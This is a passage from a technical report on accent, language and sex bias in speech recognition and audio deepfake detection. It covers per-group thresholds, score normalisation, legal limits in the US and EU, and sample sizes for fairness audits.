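| Whisper large | 26.7%, 30.1 | 33.3%, 37.6 | 24.1%, 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 31.8%, 47.6 | 38.2%, 48.3 | 28.2%, 35.3 |
| Whisper small | 32.9%, 39.4 | 38.3%, 41.9 | 30.3%, 45.1 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 29.4%, 43.3 | 28.1%, 36.0 | 27.1%, 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 40.5%, 50.8 | 26.8%, 38.2 | 29.0%, 29.0 |

Most of the gain came simply from training on accented speech. Without fine-tuning, the large Whisper model had an average error rate of 58.3%. Group DRO made Whisper worse and Meta's SeamlessM4T better. The combined objective widened the gap in four of the five Whisper sizes that Swain and colleagues tested, although they say it makes recognition fairer across accents. The gap depends on only two of the 26 accents in a 40-hour corpus, so a few speakers could change it a lot.

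Improving accuracy for the weakest groups can also reduce it for the strongest. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), a model for identifying accents in English speech was about 90% accurate on American, Canadian and Indian accents and under 50% on Asian, Australian and English ones. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) made it less accurate on American and Canadian accents and more accurate on the others. Sampling all accents equally gave similar average accuracy.

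### Separate thresholds and normalised scores

A separate threshold for each language can repair a shift in scores. Normalisation has the same purpose but keeps one threshold and rescales the scores:

s′ = (s − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of genuine speech in that language. If all scores in a language are 0.8 too high, subtracting m restores the original error rates.

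Normalisation cannot remove noise. If a language's scores are more scattered, dividing them by their standard deviation has the same effect as raising that language's threshold, so the detector makes fewer false positives but misses more fakes.

Both methods need genuine recordings in each language, made in conditions like those the detector will face in use, but no fakes. To get a false positive rate of 5%, a developer can set the threshold at the score that 5% of the genuine recordings exceed. With 100 recordings, that threshold depends on about five clips. Neither method is possible when the developer has no speech in the new language, which is the case that *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* addresses.

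Speaker verification needs recordings of strangers who speak the same language. Based on the scores Reuter and Jessen measured, Thai speakers would need a threshold of about 0.71 to get the same protection that 0.43 gives English speakers. A bank would also have to check how many Thai-speaking customers the higher threshold would lock out.

#### A test with men and women

Fursule and colleagues tested several ways of setting separate thresholds for men and women. The table shows their results for detectors trained only on women's voices, averaged over 32 kinds of attack.

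| Thresholds | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Fakes caught, women's voices | Fakes caught, men's voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 2.6% | 4.9% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| Equal false positive rates | 3.8% | 3.8% | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| Equal detection rates | 2.1% | 5.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

Each method equalised the error rate it targeted but widened the gap in the other error rate, because these detectors are worse at telling genuine speech from fake for men than for women. Across all the training mixes, equalising false positives cut the false-positive gap from 1.5 points to 0.01.

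The gap in equal error rates between the sexes stayed at 1.3 points whatever the thresholds, and Fursule and colleagues conclude that developers must address bias in training. The gap is constant by definition, though, because each sex's equal error rate is already calculated at its own threshold. It shows how much of the problem comes from weaker separation between classes, but not that separate thresholds are useless.

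They also report that equalising false positives cut the detection rate to between 84% and 92% in some training mixes. Part of this loss is hard to explain, because a threshold change that leaves the false positive rate the same should leave the detection rate the same too. With a quarter of the men's recordings in training, the women's false positive rate was 1.17% both before and after equalising, yet the share of fakes caught in women's voices fell from 98.7% to 92.4%.

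When the researchers set the thresholds on one kind of attack and applied them to another, the false positive rate rose above 70%.

Some of this may not apply to differences between languages. The men's and women's recordings came from one collection, with the same synthesisers and thousands of labelled examples per sex. Collections in different languages rarely match so well, and many languages have no labelled examples. But some of the gaps between languages are much larger and are mainly shifts in score, as with the Russian audiobooks, so separate thresholds could help more.

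#### Recognising the group first

A system with separate thresholds needs a way to choose between them. If it uses automatic language identification, it will choose the wrong threshold most often for accented speakers. Kukk and Alumäe's classifier recognised only 51.8% of non-native Estonian clips as Estonian. Suppose Estonian needs a threshold of 2.3, as in the example of the 0.8-point shift, and a detector applies the ordinary threshold of 1.5 to every clip not identified as Estonian. If accent doesn't affect the detector's scores, the false positive rate for non-native speakers is 6.7% on clips identified as Estonian, 24.2% on the rest and about 15% overall.

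Setting thresholds by group is easier when the group that most needs a different threshold is also easy to recognise. In Lonergan, Qian and colleagues' *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish* (2023), a classifier identified Ulster speech with 94% accuracy but was poor at telling Connacht from Munster. A bank can ask customers which language they will use instead of relying on a classifier, but a journalist checking an anonymous clip cannot ask the speaker.

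### Legal limits on separate thresholds

In the United States, section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who screened recorded interviews with a speech classifier could not lawfully set a separate threshold for applicants of Mexican origin. A separate threshold for Spanish-accented English would be legally risky, because accent and language, though not listed in the section, are closely tied to national origin. A single threshold can be risky too, because federal law lets applicants challenge a test that disproportionately excludes a group and is not job-related. Improving the training data or the test itself avoids this conflict. Section 106 covers only employment, so it does not prevent a bank from using separate thresholds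 for voice login.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and of biometric data that identify a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The language someone speaks is not on the list, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if they indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. A record of a customer's first language or accent could therefore qualify. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must also apply safeguards, including deleting the sensitive data afterwards. An audit is therefore easier to justify than a permanent label on each customer's account.

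### A minimum audit

An audit should cover the languages that users speak and, within each, the main dialects and the speakers' main first languages. It should report results for men and women separately, since these can differ greatly even when the accent is the same, as they did for Australians with one detector. All speakers should record on the kinds of phone that people use with the system and in the kinds of place where they use it.

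Auditors should count false positives, false negatives and cases with no decision for each group. They should use fakes from the same synthesisers in every language and report results separately for each synthesiser. In a speaker verification test, impostors should share the customer's language and accent. Fursule and colleagues also recommend publishing the make-up of the training data, which would help users predict which groups are at risk.

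Auditors should use the threshold in operation, not one chosen from the audit recordings. If the system sets thresholds by language, they should let it identify the language itself, so that the results include any errors it makes in doing so. They should repeat the audit after every update and whenever a new synthesiser comes into wide use.

The number of recordings depends on the precision needed. For an expected false positive rate p and a margin of error d, a 95% confidence interval needs about

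n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

independent recordings. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, n is 457. If the system then flags 23 of the 457 genuine recordings, the rate is 5.0%, with an interval from 3% to 7%. A margin of 1 point needs 1,825 recordings. Auditors who want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% rate in one group and 10% in another need about 430 recordings per group.

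These figures assume one recording per speaker. A detector's results on recordings of the same person tend to be correlated, so the required number of recordings rises by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of recordings per speaker and r is the correlation between their results. With five recordings each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the auditors need 1,005 recordings from 201 people. At the same correlation, ten speakers with 25 recordings each, as in the European Parliament test set, provide only about as much information as 30 independent recordings. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is then roughly 8 points, too wide to distinguish a good detector from a poor one.

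Confirming a very low error rate takes even more data. To show that its system accepts fewer than 0.1% of strangers with a given accent, a bank needs about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false accepts.
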